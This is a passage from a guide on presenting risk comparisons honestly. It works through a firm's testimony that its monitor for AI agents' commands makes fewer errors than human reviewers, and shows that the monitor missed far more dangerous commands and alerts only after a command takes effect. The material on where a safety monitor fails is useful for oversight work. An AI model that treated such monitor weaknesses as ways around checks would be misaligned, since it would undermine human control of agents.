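The next step is to write out each number with its denominator, the conditions of measurement, the spread of values and the uncertainty. "Fewer errors" looks very different once the firm separates the two kinds of error. Of the 10,000 commands, 20 were dangerous:

| | Dangerous commands missed | Safe commands flagged | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor | 12 | 38 | 50 |
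| Human reviewers | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| A program that approves everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The monitor makes a quarter as many errors as the reviewers but misses six times as many dangerous commands. A program that approved every command would score better than both on the firm's measure.

Twenty dangerous commands are too few to give precise rates. The 95% uncertainty interval for the share missed is about 39% to 78% for the monitor and 3% to 30% for the reviewers. Even so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

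The full statement is mainly for the writer, who can't shorten a claim safely without knowing what the short version leaves out. This applies even when a witness has only two minutes to speak. In the case of Rishi Sunak's claim about debt, the Office for Statistics Regulation noted that the truth of such a brief claim often depends on how the speaker would put it more fully. The regulator's standards for the public use of statistics, in *The Code of Practice for Statistics*, also cover speeches, interviews and social media posts, so a short format doesn't excuse a misleading claim.

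### Name the conclusion

The writer should then state in one sentence what the comparison is meant to make the listener believe. For the firm, that sentence is "The monitor can safely replace the reviewers." Writing the claim down makes it easy to check against the table, which does not support it.

This step guards against choosing a comparator for its effect on readers. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes the usual risk comparison as a promoter's claim that people should accept a new technology because it is no riskier than something they already do. He points out that little follows from most such comparisons, because the decision to accept a technology also depends on its benefits.

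The comparison may still support a narrower conclusion. If the monitor caught one of the two dangerous commands that the reviewers missed, it might be useful as a second check on their work. One command is very weak evidence, and reviewers might become less careful if they knew a monitor was also in use. But it gives the firm an honest reason to ask for a trial.

### Match the comparator

A quantity and the thing it is compared to should have the same unit, cover the same people or machines, and be measured under the same conditions. Each of the firm's comparisons fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

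The smoke alarm figure is also in seconds, but the conditions are very different. A house fire usually leaves people some time to escape after the alarm sounds. A command that switches on a power line while someone is repairing it can kill them at once, so an alert two seconds later is too late. The reviewers see each command before it takes effect. The comparison also holds only for typical alerts, because the slowest 1% take longer than the smoke alarm did.

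The human reviewers are the right group to compare the monitor with, because it would replace them and they judged the same commands. The problem is the unit, which counts a needless alert and a missed danger as equal. The firm can fix this by reporting the two kinds of error separately.

The firm should drop this comparison because the engineers are the wrong population and the test conditions don't match real use. Suppose only 8 of the 40 engineers had worked on power grids, and the monitor outscored 4 of them. Among engineers who know power grids, the monitor would then be better than half, not 90%, and with only eight people even that is a rough estimate. A written test about past accidents is also a poor substitute for judging live commands.

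When no available comparator matches well, a writer can still use an imperfect one if the differences are small and the listener is told about them. The Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the Scottish Government's comparison of infection rates and asked that similar comparisons in future include published sources and a clear explanation of their limitations.

### Try a comparator that points the other way

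The monitor is faster than a smoke alarm but slower than a household circuit breaker, which can cut off a short circuit in a fraction of a second. Both comparisons are true and use familiar safety devices, but they give opposite impressions of the monitor's speed. If a different comparator can reverse the impression so easily, the first one was not good evidence. The writer then has to go back to the decision and ask how fast an alert must be to prevent harm.

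People rarely do this unprompted. Fischhoff observes that a one-sided presentation need not be malicious, because speakers may be describing things in the way that makes sense to them. If that description also serves their interests, they have little reason to look for another.

The opposing comparator has to meet the same standard as the first, or the result is false balance. The table already contains a sound one for the reviewers, who flagged 198 safe commands, about five times the monitor's 38. The monitor's lower number of false alarms is a real advantage for a power company, since each one delays a necessary command, and a critic of the firm should mention it too.

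### Keep the number and the main limit in view

A comparison without its number is hard to check, and a listener can't use it to compare the monitor with a rival product. The Fukushima survey also gave some support for showing the two together. Words are a poor replacement for the number. In *Baruch Fischhoff: the importance of testing messages* (2020), an interview about Covid-19, Fischhoff says that clearly presented numbers can avoid the confusion that words such as "likely" and "rare" create.

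The writer should also rule out the false conclusion readers are most likely to draw. Here, it is probably that the monitor stops dangerous commands, since the reviewers it would replace do stop them. The sentence "The alert comes after the command has taken effect" is enough to rule this out.

Listeners often ignore caveats, especially when the caveats come last. The FDA guide describes a study of warning labels on six brands of a paint stripper that probably causes cancer. The researchers estimated how much vapour people would inhale if they read only the first five items on the label and followed that advice. The first five items on one brand's label gave much more useful advice than those on the others. The writer of a comparison should therefore put the decisive limit first, or inside the claim itself. For example, "The monitor missed 12 of 20 dangerous commands and the reviewers missed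 2" is difficult to quote without its unwelcome half. If a caveat overturns the comparison, the writer should remove the comparison instead of adding the caveat.

More information may also make a message less clear. Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules by rewriting a persuasive message about Covid-19 vaccines, which grew from 289 words to 542. Readers found the longer version slightly more effort to read, but reported understanding did not differ significantly between the two versions. This is only mildly reassuring, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), acknowledges that researchers still know too little about how to explain uncertainty to non-scientists. A writer short of space should therefore cut the facts that would not change the decision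 and keep the main uncertainty.

### Does honesty put a speaker at a disadvantage?

A firm that admits its monitor's weaknesses may lose business to a rival that doesn't. The evidence suggests that this worry is partly justified.

Kerr and colleagues ran two experiments in the UK, one with the vaccine messages and one with messages about building a nuclear power station. In each, some people read a persuasive text based on official material, and others read a version that followed the five rules. Readers rated how far they trusted the information on a scale from 1 to 7:

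| Topic | Persuasive version | Balanced version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Covid-19 vaccines | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Nuclear power | 4.70 | 4.92 |

The difference for vaccines could easily be due to chance, while the one for nuclear power was statistically significant. In both experiments, the balanced version gained the most trust among people who began with doubts about the topic. But those who read the persuasive text about nuclear power were more willing to support a new plant, even though they trusted the text less. The experiments tested all the rules together and didn't focus on comparisons, so they can't show what any one of the nine steps would do.

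Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found a clearer penalty in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents Covid-19. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as high or low, and one didn't mention it. People who read that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective. People who were told nothing about quality responded much like those told it was high. A speaker with weak evidence can therefore gain by not mentioning its quality.

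No wording will fully remove this penalty, but the committee can reduce it by putting the same questions to every witness and publishing the answers. A firm that stays silent will then look worse than one that admits a weakness. The honest firm also has an advantage if a critic is likely to testify, since a short critique removed the comparison's effect in the first asbestos trial.

### Ask listeners what they conclude

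Slovic and colleagues concluded from the surprising results on the 1988 ranking that messages should be tested, because the people who write them can't accurately predict how others will interpret them. Morgan and Fischhoff attribute this to people overestimating how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ. For example, an engineer who has worked on the monitor for years knows that an alert doesn't block a command and may not think to say so.

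Morgan and Fischhoff recommend finding out what people already believe before writing anything. Their method compares the audience's mental model, or picture of how something works, with that of experts. In interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, they found that people thought of it as lasting contamination, like toxic waste, when it is easy to fix. A message that gave only the size of the risk would not have corrected that mistake.

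The simplest test of a draft is to ask people from the intended audience to read it and say whatever comes into their minds. Fischhoff says that this costs essentially nothing and that releasing untested messages is "a kind of public health malpractice." The tester should then ask what the readers conclude and include questions with right answers. For the monitor, these could be:

- If an agent sends a dangerous command, will the monitor stop it before it takes effect?
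- Which misses more dangerous commands, the monitor or the reviewers?

The correct answers are "no" and "the monitor", and people who had read only the original testimony would probably get both wrong. Asking "Was that clear?" is much less useful. Julie Downs, who wrote the FDA guide's chapter on evaluation, warns that people are often unaware of what they don't know and may give the answers they think the researcher wants. The questions should therefore come from someone who didn't write the draft.

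A small test can find common misunderstandings but may miss rare ones. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science*, a plan for a Norwegian study, cites advice to interview about 10 to 15 varied people when exploring mental models. Suppose 12 people read a draft. If one reader in five would misunderstand it, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will. If one in 20 would, the chance is 46%. Even if none of the 12 misunderstands it, up to 22% of the wider audience still might, at the 95% confidence level.

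A firm that is short of time should still test the comparison on a few readers, because even three have about an even chance of revealing a mistake that one person in five would make. The readers should come from outside the firm, because colleagues already know what the draft is supposed to mean. If a major law depends on the comparison, the firm should pay for a randomised experiment in which some people see the comparison and others see only the plain numbers.

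### Correct it where people heard it

A misleading comparison can stay in use after evidence against it is published, as NHTSA's 94% figure did for almost seven years after the agency's own warning. The writer should decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, the firm could agree to issue a correction if a news report or a legislator's speech says that the monitor stops dangerous commands.

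The correction should repeat the original claim, explain what was wrong with it and give the better figure. Replacing the claim without saying so is riskier. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* reports that health authorities and governments did not always explain candidly why their Covid-19 advice had changed, and that people sometimes found the messages untruthful and inconsistent as a result.

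A correction also has to reach the people who heard the mistake. The firm should write to the committee, ask it to add the letter to the hearing record, and put a notice on any web page that carries the testimony. The firm could write: "We told you that our monitor makes fewer errors than human reviewers. That is true of all errors combined, but the monitor missed 12 of 20 dangerous commands and the reviewers missed 2."

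### The testimony, rewritten

Following the steps before the hearing would have spared the firm that letter. In under 120 words, it could have said:

> We would like you to allow a trial of our monitor as a second check, with human reviewers still approving every command. We gave the monitor and the reviewers the same 10,000 past commands, of which 20 were dangerous. The monitor missed 12 and raised 38 false alarms, while the reviewers missed 2 and raised 198. With so few dangerous commands, these rates are uncertain. The monitor caught one of the two dangerous commands that the reviewers missed. Its alerts usually come about two seconds after a command takes effect, so it cannot prevent immediate harm.

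Only the comparison with the reviewers remains, because it is the only one that bears on the committee's choice. The 40-second delays are also left out, because the committee doesn't need them to see that the monitor can't replace people who act before a command takes effect. They belong in the firm's written evidence.

The firm may dislike this version because it gives up the larger sale. But the monitor's performance is the reason for that loss, and better wording can't fix it.

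### Questions for legislators and journalists

People who hear a comparison can use the same steps to question it. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* (Danopoulos, Aston and colleagues, 2025) similarly turns the five rules into 25 questions for judging policy recommendations in scientific papers. Assessors must give a reason for each answer, and they can answer "no information" when a paper doesn't give enough detail. That option is also useful for testimony, because it records that a figure is missing. One of the questions is whether the paper considered leaving the current policy unchanged, which the monitor's seller would have found difficult to answer.

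A shorter list for comparisons, with one question for each of the nine steps, could be:

1. How does this comparison bear on what we are deciding?
2. What did you count, per what and under what conditions, and what happened in the worst cases?
3. What do you want us to conclude?
4. Did you measure both things in the same way, and is this what we would otherwise use?
5. Which comparison would your strongest critic choose?
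6. What is the number without the comparison?
7. What would it be wrong to conclude from this?
8. Who outside your organisation has read this, and what did they think it meant?
9. If it turns out to mislead people, how will you correct it?

A legislator with time for only one question should usually ask how the product compares with the current arrangement on the harm that matters most. Here that would be "How many dangerous commands does your monitor miss, and how many do the reviewers miss?" The question is specific enough that an evasive answer would be obvious. A journalist who gets no reply before the deadline can print the plain number, leave out the comparison and report that the firm did not answer.
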